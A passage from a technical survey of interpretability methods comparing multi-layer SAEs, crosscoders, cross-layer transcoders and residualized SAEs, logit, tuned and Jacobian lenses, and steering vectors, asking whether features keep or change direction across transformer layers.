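Training one dictionary on several layers avoids having to match latents between layers afterwards. But researchers must first decide what makes a feature at one layer the same as a feature at another, and four designs define this differently. A multi-layer SAE uses the same latents, with the same directions, at every layer. A crosscoder gives each latent one activation for all layers but a separate decoder vector for each layer. A cross-layer transcoder predicts the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, using latents that are computed from one layer and contribute to later ones. A residualized SAE represents only the part of a layer's activations that a linear map can't predict from an earlier layer.

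Suppose a feature has length 1 along u after layer 1, and after layer 2 it points 60 degrees away. Layer 2 may have rotated it to 0.5u + 0.87v, where v is at right angles to u. Or it may have left the original write alone and added 1.73v, giving a vector of length 2 in the same new direction. With enough latents, each design could learn the following:

| Design | Rotation | Copying |
|---|---|---|
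| Multi-layer SAE | Two latents, 60° apart | The same two latents |
| Crosscoder | One latent with decoder vectors 60° apart, of lengths 1 and 1 | One latent with decoder vectors 60° apart, of lengths 1 and 2 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | One latent with decoder vectors 120° apart | One latent with decoder vectors 90° apart |
| Residualized SAE | A latent at layer 1, none at layer 2 | The same |

### The same directions at every layer

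Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, treated the vectors from different layers as separate training examples for a single SAE. For a vector h with reconstruction ĥ, the loss is

‖h − ĥ‖² / Var(h) + (1/32)‖e − ê‖²

Dividing by the variance keeps layers with long vectors from dominating the loss. The second term keeps latents in use by training those that haven't fired for 10 million tokens to reconstruct the error e = h − ĥ. Their reconstruction is ê. At each layer and token, the SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest activations, 32 in the main experiments, and sets the rest to zero, so the loss doesn't need a penalty for active latents.

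Lawson and colleagues expected latents to "switch on" at a token and remain active at later layers, because the residual stream carries content forward. They tested this mainly on Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Over 10 million tokens, most latents were active at several layers. But on a single prompt, most were active at only one layer, which could differ from token to token.

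A latent's spread across layers was measured as the variance of the layer number, with each layer weighted by the latent's activation there. If a latent fires only at layer 3 on half of its tokens and only at layer 9 on the other half, the variance is 0 for each token but 9 when the tokens are pooled. The pooled variance of a latent averaged 54 to 88% of the variance over all latents together, depending on the model. The variance for a single token was only about 1 to 10% of the latent's pooled variance.

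In a deep model, those percentages still allow some persistence. For example, suppose a latent in a 24-layer model has a pooled variance of about 34, which is 70% of the variance of an even spread over all layers. One percent of 34 is roughly the variance of a latent equally active at two neighbouring layers, and 10% is roughly that of a latent equally active at six consecutive layers. Since the percentages are averages, they could also come from a mix of many single-layer latents and a few that last for many layers.

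The pooled share generally increased with model size, as did the cosine similarity between the vectors of neighbouring layers. But the entropy of a latent's distribution over layers rose only slightly, and the fraction of layers at which a latent fired at least 10,000 times didn't rise.

Lawson and colleagues then gave each layer its own basis by passing the vectors through tuned lenses before encoding. These are pre-trained affine maps from each layer's coordinates to the last layer's. They expected latents to be active at more layers, but the pooled share fell to between 37 and 41%. The single-token share rose, partly because it is a fraction of the pooled variance. If the pooled variance falls by a third, the single-token share rises by half even if the variance for each token stays the same. This is weak evidence against a shared rotation as the main reason latents are active at only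 a few layers, because tuned lenses are trained to reproduce the model's final predictions and may not align the features of different layers.

### Why a latent might be active at only one layer

Lawson and colleagues attribute the result to drift, and perhaps to the growing size of the changes each layer makes. The simplest kind of drift fits the measurements poorly. In the 60-degree example, one latent is active only at layer 1 and the other only at layer 2, for every token. If all features drifted like this, each latent would be active at only one layer, and its pooled variance would be about as low as its single-token variance. The measured pooled variance was 10 to 100 times higher than the single-token variance.

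Drift could still explain the pattern if features reuse one another's directions. Suppose that by layer 2 one feature has drifted into the direction that a second feature had at layer 1. The latent for that direction would fire on tokens with the second feature at layer 1 and on tokens with the first at layer 2, so its meaning would change between layers. One could check this by comparing the texts that activate it at each layer.

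Slow drift should also leave near-copies in the dictionary. If a feature turned by Oskin's 29 degrees per layer and had a latent for each layer, neighbouring latents would have a cosine of about 0.87. The average cosine between a latent's decoder vector and its nearest neighbour was only 0.28 in Pythia-70m and 0.18 in Pythia-1.4b, compared with about 0.18 and 0.10 for random vectors of the same number and width. Lawson and colleagues also built an artificial dictionary of noisy copies, whose cosines clustered around 0.5, or 60 degrees. The trained dictionaries had far fewer such pairs. However, if a feature's directions at two layers were 60 degrees apart, a dictionary with too few latents might cover both with one latent halfway between them. That latent would capture 75% of the feature's squared length at each layer and look like a feature that had persisted.

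Growing norms are another possible cause. The SAE standardizes every vector, so a fixed-size addition to the residual stream makes up a smaller share of the SAE's input as the stream grows. Suppose a latent starts with twice the activation it needs to be among the top 32, and the cut-off stays the same. It would stay active for six more layers at the 11% growth per layer measured in GPT-2 small, and for two more at Qwen3-8B-Base's 33%. A latent that starts only 10% above the cut-off would fall below it at the next layer in both models.

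The cut-off can also turn latents off without any growth. Exactly 32 latents are active at each layer, regardless of how much the stream contains, so a latent ranked 30th can fall to 33rd and turn off when a layer adds new content. The ranking depends on what else is present at that token, so the layer at which a latent drops out would vary between tokens, as observed. The feature is then still in the stream, in the same direction, but below the cut-off. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) loosens this constraint in cross-layer transcoders by pooling the activations of all L layers and keeping the L × k largest, so a layer with more content can have more active latents, though a weak latent can still fall below the cut-off.

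The cut-off explains the variation between tokens with the fewest extra assumptions, but the published variances can't rule out drift with reused directions. Looking at activations before the cut-off would help distinguish the two. A latent just below the threshold at the next layer suggests a threshold effect. A halved activation would fit a 60-degree turn, if the stream's norm and the feature's strength stayed the same.

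### A separate direction at each layer

The crosscoder allows drift from the start. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, compute each latent's activation from all layers at once and use it to rebuild all of them:

z = ReLU(Σ_ℓ E_ℓ h_ℓ + b)

loss = Σ_ℓ ‖h_ℓ − ĥ_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i z_i Σ_ℓ ‖d_(i,ℓ)‖

Here E_ℓ is the encoder for layer ℓ, d_(i,ℓ) is latent i's decoder vector at that layer, and λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. In the rotation example, the crosscoder's single latent has a penalty of 2λ, the same as two separate latents that each cover one layer. Merging them saves a dictionary entry but doesn't lower the penalty. If the penalty instead used the square root of the decoder vectors' summed squared lengths, the merged latent's penalty would be only 1.41λ, but this would also favor merging features that merely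 tend to occur together.

On an 18-layer model, the crosscoder had a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, which indicates that the layers have a lot of linearly related content. It needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach a given loss.

Most latents' decoder vectors were longest at one layer and became shorter on either side, often gradually, though many stayed fairly long across most or all of the model. Lindsey and colleagues rescaled each layer's activations before training, so if one layer added a vector to the residual stream and later layers left it intact, its decoder vectors would also get shorter as the stream's norm grew.

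The directions were much more stable across layers than expected by chance, but they drifted substantially, even where the decoder vectors' norms stayed large. Some latents kept nearly the same direction wherever they were strong, while others persisted throughout the model but changed direction quickly from layer to layer. The drift is consistent with Henry's low cosines for named concepts. The evidence consists of plots for individual latents, including 36 chosen at random, and Lindsey and colleagues call their results preliminary.

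Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on the stream before a feed-forward block and on the block's output. Some latents appeared only before the block, some only in its output, and some in both. For latents in both, the two directions had a weak positive correlation on average. They suggest that feed-forward blocks pass on many features along a different axis, which could explain the drift. Since the block's output is added to the stream, this would be the kind of copying shown in the table.

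A crosscoder can't show which layer a feature appears at for a particular token, because each latent has one activation for all layers. Lawson and colleagues tried a similar design first and abandoned it partly for this reason.

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, question whether crosscoder latents span layers. They trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four models. For each latent, they added up the lengths of its decoder vectors and divided by the longest, which gives 8 if all are equal and 1 if only one is nonzero. The average was above 7. They then set each layer's input to zero in turn, measured how much the latent's activation changed, and applied the same formula to the changes. This average was about 2. They conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to recover features that span layers.

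But a feature can span layers even if the encoder reads only one of them. In the rotation example, an encoder could read the feature from layer 1, from layer 2, or half from each, and get the same activation. The score would be 1 in the first two cases and 2 in the third, although the feature is present at both layers in all three. A low score is a bigger problem for measuring drift from decoder angles. If a latent's activation depends only on layer 3, its decoder vector at layer 10 is whatever best predicts layer 10 from that activation. That could be the same feature in a new direction or a different feature that usually follows it.

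Demou and colleagues' own version builds the weights for all layers from shared components and randomly zeroes out layers during training. This doubled the score, which isn't surprising because the score itself measures the effect of zeroing out layers. On Pythia-410M, using the shared components without zeroing left the score near 2 but gave latents that classified texts better. Their average F1 was 74 out of 100, compared with 68 with zeroing, 65 for separate SAEs and 47 for an ordinary crosscoder. Latents can therefore be more useful without depending on more layers, although each figure comes from a single training run.

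### Predicting what each layer writes

Cross-layer transcoders model feed-forward writes, not the whole stream. In the version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*, each latent reads the stream at one layer and helps predict the feed-forward writes at that layer and every later one. With m_ℓ for the actual write and z_k for the activations of the latents that read layer k,

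m̂_ℓ = Σ_(k≤ℓ) D_(k→ℓ) z_k

loss = Σ_ℓ ‖m_ℓ − m̂_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i tanh(c‖D_i‖z_i)

where D_i contains all of latent i's decoder vectors, c is a constant, and the last sum runs over the latents of every layer. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active latent costs about λ however many layers it writes to.

Each decoder vector describes an addition, so the angle between two of them differs from the angle by which the feature turned. Suppose feed-forward blocks make both writes in the example, and the first write is u. Rotating the feature by 60 degrees then requires a second write of −0.5u + 0.87v, which is 120 degrees from u. Copying requires a second write of 1.73v, which is 90 degrees from u. An angle above 90 degrees means the later write partly cancels the earlier one, so a cross-layer transcoder could distinguish rotation from copying, at least when attention plays no part in the turn.

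The sparsity penalty makes such readings risky. Suppose the block at layer 5 writes p, and the block at layer 8 reads p and writes q. Describing these steps with two latents incurs a penalty of 2λ, while a single latent that writes p at layer 5 and q at layer 8 incurs only λ. The single latent gives the same prediction but omits the step from p to q, so q looks like p in a new direction even though it is a newly computed feature. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports this problem in a small Boolean model whose true circuit was known, and gives preliminary evidence of it in language models.

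This makes it harder to interpret how widely the latents write. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measures that spread as the fraction of a latent's decoder norm that lies in layers after the one it reads. A high fraction could mean that the feature persists, or that the penalty favors merging steps.

It's also unclear how much the predictions improve when a transcoder writes to several layers. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the feed-forward blocks of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, and the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original model's in half of the test cases. In their tests, cross-layer transcoders did better than ones that write to a single layer. But in vision transformers, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two kinds performed very similarly.

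### Removing what an earlier layer predicts

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, fit an affine map from one selected layer to the next and train the later SAE on what the map misses:

r = h_later − (B h_earlier + c)

loss = (1/d)‖r/σ − r̂‖²

Here d is the width of the stream, σ rescales r to a standard size, and r̂ is the SAE's reconstruction from k active latents. In the 60-degree example, B can capture the turn by mapping u to the new direction, so the feature leaves nothing in r and the later SAE needs no latent for it. With many features, B can turn each one independently only if their earlier directions are linearly independent, which is impossible when there are more features than dimensions. B would capture turns that all features share, but some of the drift specific to one feature would remain in r and look like new content.

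The aim was to replace activations at several layers in the same run, which is difficult with ordinary SAEs because each later SAE receives vectors that earlier replacements have changed. In Gemma-2-9B, replacing activations at four to seven layers raised the model's prediction loss by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary SAEs and by 0.74 to 1.09 with residualized ones. In Pythia-1.4B, where Poduval and colleagues replaced activations at four layers, residualized SAEs did better with 160 or 320 active latents, but ordinary SAEs did better when few were active.

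The residualized SAEs explained less of the activations' variance in every Pythia setting, 78 to 86% compared with 82 to 90% for ordinary SAEs. But they preserved the model's predictions better when every SAE received unaltered vectors. With 320 active latents, they gave a prediction loss of 2.40, close to the unmodified model's 2.26. Part of this advantage may come from using more latents, since the reconstruction at the fourth layer builds on those at the first three and can use four times as many active latents as an ordinary SAE.

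Poduval and colleagues also tried to remove a misleading attribute from the information a classifier used, by turning off the latents associated with it. In Pythia, ordinary SAEs usually did this better than residualized ones, and turning off residualized latents at all four layers together gave a worse result than no intervention.

The affine maps explained a large share of the later activations' variance, though less in Gemma when the selected layers were farther apart. They could fit this well whether features kept their directions or all rotated together. To tell which, one could extract the rotation from the matrix B, as its polar factor, and apply it to the decoder vectors of an ordinary SAE trained on the earlier layer. If the features had mostly rotated together, the rotated vectors should match those of an SAE trained on the later layer better than the original vectors do.

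## Reading early layers with the output decoder

A fitted map between two layers shows how their activations correspond, but not what the activations mean. A lens maps a layer's vector to the last layer and then applies the model's own unembedding, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens describe the vector, and the method doesn't require labelled texts or a trained dictionary. The three main lenses replace the skipped layers with different maps, so each lens is a hypothesis about how directions at layer ℓ relate to directions at the output.

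### Three maps to the last layer

The model's own scores are W_U norm(h_L), where h_L is the vector after the last layer, norm is the final normalization and W_U is the unembedding. Since h_L is h_ℓ plus every later write, the simplest lens just leaves the later writes out:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = W_U norm(h_ℓ)

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, credit this method to a 2020 post by a writer known as nostalgebraist. The method needs no fitting. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), it assumes that a concept at layer ℓ already lies along the direction it will have at the output.

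Belrose and colleagues' own method, the tuned lens, replaces the identity with an affine map for each layer, called a translator:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Training starts from the identity and adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's next-token probabilities and the model's final ones. The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are equal. The model stays fixed. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of translators takes less than an hour on eight GPUs.

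The Jacobian lens comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here each entry gives the change in one coordinate of the last layer's vector per unit change in one coordinate of h_ℓ. The lens uses its average:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t)]

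Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

The average runs over texts, over source positions t, and over target positions t′ at or after t, so it includes effects on later tokens. To compute it, Gurnee and colleagues follow these steps:

1. Run the model on a text of 128 tokens.
2. Take one coordinate of the last layer's vector, sum it over all positions, and backpropagate. This gives its derivative with respect to every earlier layer's vector at every position.
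3. Repeat for every coordinate, average over source positions, and then average over 1,000 texts.

A model 4,096 dimensions wide needs 4,096 such derivatives per text, but they only have to be computed once. *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced ready-made lenses for 12 models, most of which anyone can download. The Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens when J_ℓ is the identity, and unlike the tuned lens, it has no constant term.

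### A vocabulary of two tokens

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary has two tokens. The unembedding takes the first coordinate as the score for "cat" and the second as the score for "dog". At layer ℓ the vector is (0, 1), so the logit lens gives "dog". The model's output is "cat", which could happen in several ways. (The example leaves out normalization and effects on later positions.)

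| What the remaining layers do | Last vector | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn every vector clockwise by 60° | (0.87, 0.50) | dog | cat | cat |
| Add (2, 0) at every token | (2, 1) | dog | cat | dog |
| Add (2, 0), fetched from another position, only in texts where h_ℓ is (0, 1) | (2, 1) | dog | cat | dog |

Only the rotation is drift. In that case, the derivative is the same rotation for every text, so J_ℓ maps (0, 1) to (0.87, 0.50) and corrects the readout. A translator can learn the same map.

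If the later layers add the same vector at every token, no direction has changed, but the logit lens still gives the wrong output because it omits this constant. The tuned lens learns the constant as b_ℓ. The Jacobian lens also omits it, because a constant has a derivative of zero, but it correctly identifies the effect of the vector being decoded, which does raise the score of "dog".

When the addition comes from another position, the vector (0, 1) occurs in the same texts as the output "cat" but does not help produce it. The tuned lens still learns to turn the second coordinate into a score for "cat", because this predicts the output perfectly. The Jacobian lens gives "dog", because changing h_ℓ would not change what the other position adds.

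### Where the logit lens fails

Belrose and colleagues report that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other models. On a sample text, it gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. It also worked poorly on BLOOM and OPT 125M, where in more than half the layers its top prediction was often the token the model had just read. If that token's starting vector still dominates the residual stream, the lens may be correctly decoding the input token rather than the model's prediction.

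"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also measures bias by averaging each token's predicted probability over many texts and comparing the averages with those of the final layer. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's averages differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits. By this measure, the final predictions of the small Pythia 160M differ from those of Pythia 12B by only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better in every model tested.

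A translator corrects for missing constants as well as changed directions, so not all of this improvement is evidence of drift. Belrose and colleagues consider both explanations. To test for drift, they compared the covariance matrices of activations at different layers of Pythia 12B. Two outlier coordinates that appear at layer 4 dominated the comparison. Without them, the matrices grew steadily less alike as the layers got farther apart. But covariance also changes when a layer adds new content without changing the old directions, and it stays the same if a layer rotates features among directions of equal variance.

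A lens with a constant but no matrix would separate the two explanations. Belrose and colleagues define this version as a step towards their own. Gurnee and colleagues made a similar comparison on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by removing the constant from a trained tuned lens. In the first third of the network, its readouts were then almost identical to the logit lens's. The tuned lens's advantage there came from predicting the same common tokens whatever the input, not from finding features in new directions. If they trained the lens as Belrose and colleagues did, the matrix may have stayed near the identity partly because it started there. Either way, the tuned lens's better predictions in those layers are weak evidence for or against drift.

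### Using one layer's translator at another

Belrose and colleagues also applied each layer's translator to the other layers of Pythia 12B. Like the probe transfer experiments described earlier, this tests whether a readout persists across layers, but here the readout is the whole next-token prediction instead of one property. They define the transfer penalty as the translator's loss at the new layer minus its loss at the layer it was trained on. Penalties were low overall, especially between neighbouring layers. They were higher between layers with dissimilar covariances (a rank correlation of −0.78 between penalty and similarity). Penalty and similarity both change with the distance between layers, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

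The definition makes transfer to later layers look easier than it is. Later vectors usually contain more of the answer, which can hide the cost of using the wrong translator. Suppose the losses are as follows:

| | Applied to layer 10 | Applied to layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 10's translator | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Layer 20's translator | 4.6 | 3.0 |

Using the other layer's translator raises the loss by 0.6 at both layer 10 and layer 20. But the penalty is −0.4 for using layer 10's translator at layer 20 and 1.6 for using layer 20's translator at layer 10, because the penalty compares each translator's loss at two different layers, and the loss is lower at layer 20. Comparing translators at the same layer would remove this effect.

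It might also explain part of why penalties were higher when a translator from layer 5 or later, where the outlier coordinates are present, was applied to a layer without them than in the reverse case. Belrose and colleagues connect this difference to the outliers, but these transfers also all run from later layers to earlier ones. The low penalties support the claim that the readout of the model's prediction changes little between neighbouring layers. Individual features could still change direction, especially those that contribute little to predicting the next token.

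### Comparing the lenses on unspoken steps

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on prompts that require the model to work out something that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In one, the model had to identify Mars to answer "red". The Jacobian lens's top tokens were "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but word fragments below 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% depth onwards.

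They then tested six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, such as spelling errors, rhymes and arithmetic. A lens scored higher if it ranked the concept nearer the top of its list at some layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, though only modestly better than the logit lens on two of them. The tuned lens came last. It found almost nothing on the two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break, as expected, since it is trained to predict the next token. The tuned lens was the best of the three at predicting the next token, while the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network.

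Agreement between the lenses depended strongly on depth:

| Depth | Logit and Jacobian lenses | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | Token directions nearly at right angles, top tokens almost never the same | Token directions close to the logit lens's (cosine about 0.9), but different top tokens |
| 38–58% | Cosine rises from near 0 to about 0.7, top tokens still mostly different | Already gives the eventual output |
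| 62–92% | Top tokens increasingly the same | Still differs from both |
| Last few layers | Nearly identical | Nearly identical to both |

A lens's score for a token, before normalization, is the dot product of h_ℓ with the direction the lens assigns to that token. This direction is the token's row in the unembedding, w, for the logit lens and J_ℓᵀw for the Jacobian lens. A cosine of 0.7 between these directions corresponds to an angle of 46 degrees, but this does not necessarily mean that the features for these tokens turn by 46 degrees before the output.

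Copying would also give low cosines. In the earlier example, a block detects u and adds 2v. If the unembedding reads a token along v, the logit lens's direction for that token is v at every layer, while the Jacobian lens's direction before the block is v + 2u. Their cosine is 0.45, even though anything already written along v keeps its direction and its effect. The low cosine does show that later blocks will also raise the token's score in response to u. The cosines therefore show how incompletely the output direction accounts for the token's score at each layer, but not whether features rotate or later blocks copy them.

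A smaller example from an open model shows the same order. *J-Space* (2026) ran Gemma-3-4b, which has 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spider" and "legs" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26. In the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layers 22 to 24.

Replications are mixed. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports reproducing the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B and finds the comparison of lenses persuasive. *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* found that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested, including on a task chosen because the theory predicts that the Jacobian lens will do better. In each of the first nine layers, it ranked the correct answer below 400th. Too little data is an unlikely cause, because refitting on 150 texts instead of 30 hardly changed the results,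 and Gurnee and colleagues needed only 10 texts to beat the other lenses on Sonnet 4.5. Ranking the correct answer tests prediction, which the Jacobian lens also did badly on Sonnet 4.5. The logit lens also already works fairly well on GPT-2, which leaves less to correct. But neither point explains the loss on the task chosen to match the theory. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how well their findings hold for smaller models.

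### What a failed readout can mean

If a lens doesn't detect a concept at some layer, the model may represent the concept in a different direction there, may not have computed it yet, or may use it only for purposes other than outputting the word for it.

If the output decoder can't read a concept at an early layer, the concept may be in another direction or not there yet. Training a probe for the concept at that layer and testing it on new texts can help distinguish the two. If the probe works, the information is present. If it fails, the concept could still be there in a form that a linear probe can't read. A lens that never sees labels for the concept offers similar evidence. On a prompt containing a protein sequence and another containing a face drawn in text characters, the logit lens gave mostly noise, but the Jacobian lens gave a coherent series of relevant words. This suggests that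 the concepts were present in another direction rather than absent.

In at least some models, the final prediction does appear late. In Oskin's 12-layer models, it became the top decoded token for good at layer 9.2 on average, and at 39% of positions this happened only at the last layer. Oskin points out that no decoder can show whether the model built a prediction by adding content or by rotating what was already there, because both produce the same vector. The evidence for addition came from the geometry of the change between layers.

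Finding out whether a concept in another direction is on its way to the output requires changing the concept and checking whether the scores of related words change. If only other behaviour changes, the model is using the concept for something else. Gurnee and colleagues had a model continue text broken into lines of a fixed width. The model broke its own lines at about the right column, which requires some record of line length, but number words were almost entirely absent from the Jacobian lens. When they asked the model for the length of a line, number words appeared in the lens at many positions. Changing the task in this way helps distinguish content that isn't there yet from content that is present but not being prepared for output. The experiment covered only 11 passages.

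Oskin argues that models keep most intermediate content away from the output directions because attention averages vectors from many positions, and if those vectors carried next-token predictions, the averaging would blur them together. Oskin tested this by rotating these vectors 10 degrees towards the output directions, which raised the model's loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. When each position kept its own rotated vector and no averaging took place, the ratio fell to 1.05, so the damage comes from the averaging.

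Oskin's angles show something more limited. At every layer, attention's writes were 75 to 96 degrees from the final prediction, and Oskin concludes that the unembedding discards them. But Oskin passed each write through the unembedding and compared the resulting vocabulary scores with the model's final scores. An angle of 90 degrees therefore means that the write favours a pattern of tokens unrelated to the final one. An unembedding with 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions would normally respond at least weakly to every direction, so the logit lens can return confident-looking tokens for content that has nothing to do with the output.

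### When the lens supplies the answer

When the tuned lens reads "red" at 38% of the model's depth, the model may already have computed the answer, or the translator may have learned which colour usually follows from the content at that layer. Belrose and colleagues train translators on the model's own predictions instead of the correct next tokens, so that training doesn't push them to learn more than the model has learned. But a translator can still learn to infer what the model computes only in later layers.

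The simplest check is to replace the vector with the layer's average. If the readout stays the same, it comes from the constant. If the readout changes, the next step is to intervene on the model, for example by removing the direction the lens relies on and seeing whether the model's output changes. Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions whose removal changed the tuned lens's output most, then removed them from the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, three quarters of the way through the network, a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but little on the model. This suggests that the tuned lens doesn't rely only on coincidental correlations, at least at that layer.

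A direction can influence both the lens and the model but affect their predictions differently. Belrose and colleagues therefore replaced the content along the ten most influential directions with content from another text and checked whether the two sets of predictions changed in the same way. In Pythia 160M, the changes were more similar at later layers, and somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. A translator should do worse on this test in early layers whether it infers the answer itself or reads content that is already present but that later layers process further.

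When a model reasons through steps it does not write out, swapping directions can show whether the intermediate concept or the answer affects the output first. Gurnee and colleagues swapped pairs of Jacobian lens directions in Sonnet 4.5, such as the one for "spider" with the one for "ant". Swapping intermediate concepts changed the output in earlier layers than swapping answers did, by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model is not yet using the answer at the layer where the tuned lens first decodes it. The evidence is not conclusive, because the Jacobian lens's direction for the answer may be inaccurate in those earlier layers.

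The Jacobian lens can also show what a feature leads the model to say instead of what the feature represents. If a feature for ripe tomatoes usually makes the model say "red", the lens will list "red" whether or not the layer represents colour separately. Removing the Jacobian lens's directions changed the output on two-step questions about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions, and swapping its directions redirected answers more often. Part of this advantage comes from the lens's design, since it is built to find directions with large effects. The swaps are better evidence than the removals because they test a prediction about which answer should appear.

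### Where the average derivative breaks down

A derivative describes the effect of a very small change, which can be quite different from the effect of switching a feature on. Suppose a feature's strength y is either 0 or 3, and a later block's response is 0 when y is below 1, rises linearly between 1 and 2, and stays at 2 when y is above 2. The response is flat at both y = 0 and y = 3, so the average derivative is 0 and the Jacobian lens misses the feature. Yet switching the feature on changes the response by 2, and a straight line fitted to the two cases has a slope of about 0.67.

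If y were Gaussian with the same mean and variance, the average derivative and the fitted slope would both be 0.52. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a more general form of this equality to connect the Jacobian lens to the best linear readout, and works out how the two differ when activations are not Gaussian. Oskin's small models, described earlier, showed such a difference within single layers.

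Effects can also cancel in the average. If a feature raises a token's score in half of all contexts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, its average derivative is zero. Golden's matrices each reproduce a model's output almost exactly for a single input. This suggests that the limitation comes more from using the same linear map for every text than from using a linear map at all.

These errors can build up over layers, so the lens should be least reliable in early layers. It gave mostly noise in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether those layers lack content the model could put into words or the lens fails to read it. *U-Space* (2026) describes the R-Lens, a variant by Blank and colleagues that changes the backward pass to limit this buildup. It reads earlier layers more cleanly, so at least some of the noise seems to come from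 the original lens. *U-Space* reads all its models at two thirds of their depth, where the original lens works better.

The vocabulary also limits what the decoder can show, because each direction belongs to a single token. A concept like "prompt injection" appears as two separate words at best, and a concept with no common name may not appear at all. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looks for multi-word names by taking the first token of each main word and checking whether any of these tokens ranks in the top 100. It then subtracts the rate at which an unrelated control name passes the same test, because some tokens rank highly regardless of what the model represents.

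## Adding a direction at different layers and reordering layers

Gurnee and colleagues redirected a model's answers by swapping lens directions, but they used a different pair of directions at each layer, so their result doesn't show whether a single direction keeps its effect across layers. Most steering experiments have the same limit. In a layer sweep, researchers extract a vector at each layer and add it at that same layer, which shows where the model responds to steering. Testing whether a direction keeps its effect requires a transfer test, in which researchers add a vector from one layer at another.

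### Layer sweeps

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model, on the word "weddings" and on a blank space. They subtracted the blank space's activations at one layer from those for "weddings", then added the difference at the same layer while the model continued another text. This already worked at the first layer. It worked best at layer 6, where over 90% of continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering, and became less effective at later layers. Turner and colleagues describe the middle layers as the most effective, although layer 6 is only an eighth of the way through the model.

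In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged such differences over many pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair asked the same multiple-choice question but ended with different answers. They tested the resulting vectors at each layer in turn in two Llama 2 Chat models, for seven behaviours including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination. The effects peaked around layer 13 of 32 in the smaller model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the larger one. The size of the effect varied a lot between behaviours. At layer 13 of the larger model, adding the hallucination vector raised the average probability of the hallucinated answer from 0.54 to 0.78, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.42. Adding the sycophancy vector did not raise the probability of the sycophantic answer (0.63 before, 0.60 after).

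Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, found that steering works best at different layers for different concepts, and that the best layer also depends on the strength of the vector. A test that uses one layer for all concepts can therefore make some of them look impossible to steer. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) tested feed-forward steering of sentiment at layers 7, 14 and 21 of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B and found a consistently detectable effect only at layer 14.

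Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tested five behaviours in three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters. At each layer from 10 to 31, they tried five strengths and kept the best. With steering at the best layer, the share of answers in which Gemma-2-9B-IT preferred a small immediate reward rose from 24% to 98%. The share of hallucinated answers rose from 32% to 96%, and the share of sycophantic ones from 54% to 78%.

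### Moving a vector to another layer

Panickssery and colleagues also took the vectors from layer 13 of the 7B model and added them at its other layers. The vectors still worked, and at some earlier layers they worked better than at layer 13, but the effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They conclude that the direction is a general representation of the behaviour rather than one specific to a single layer.

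The success at earlier layers is weak evidence for this. A vector added at layer 8 stays in the residual stream, so it reaches layer 13 unless a block in between cancels it. Adding it at layer 8 therefore has most of the effect of adding it at layer 13, even if no block in between reads that direction. The vector also has a fixed length, while the stream grows with depth. If the stream grew by 10% per layer, the vector would be about 1.6 times as large relative to the stream at layer 8 as at layer 13, which could explain why it worked better there.

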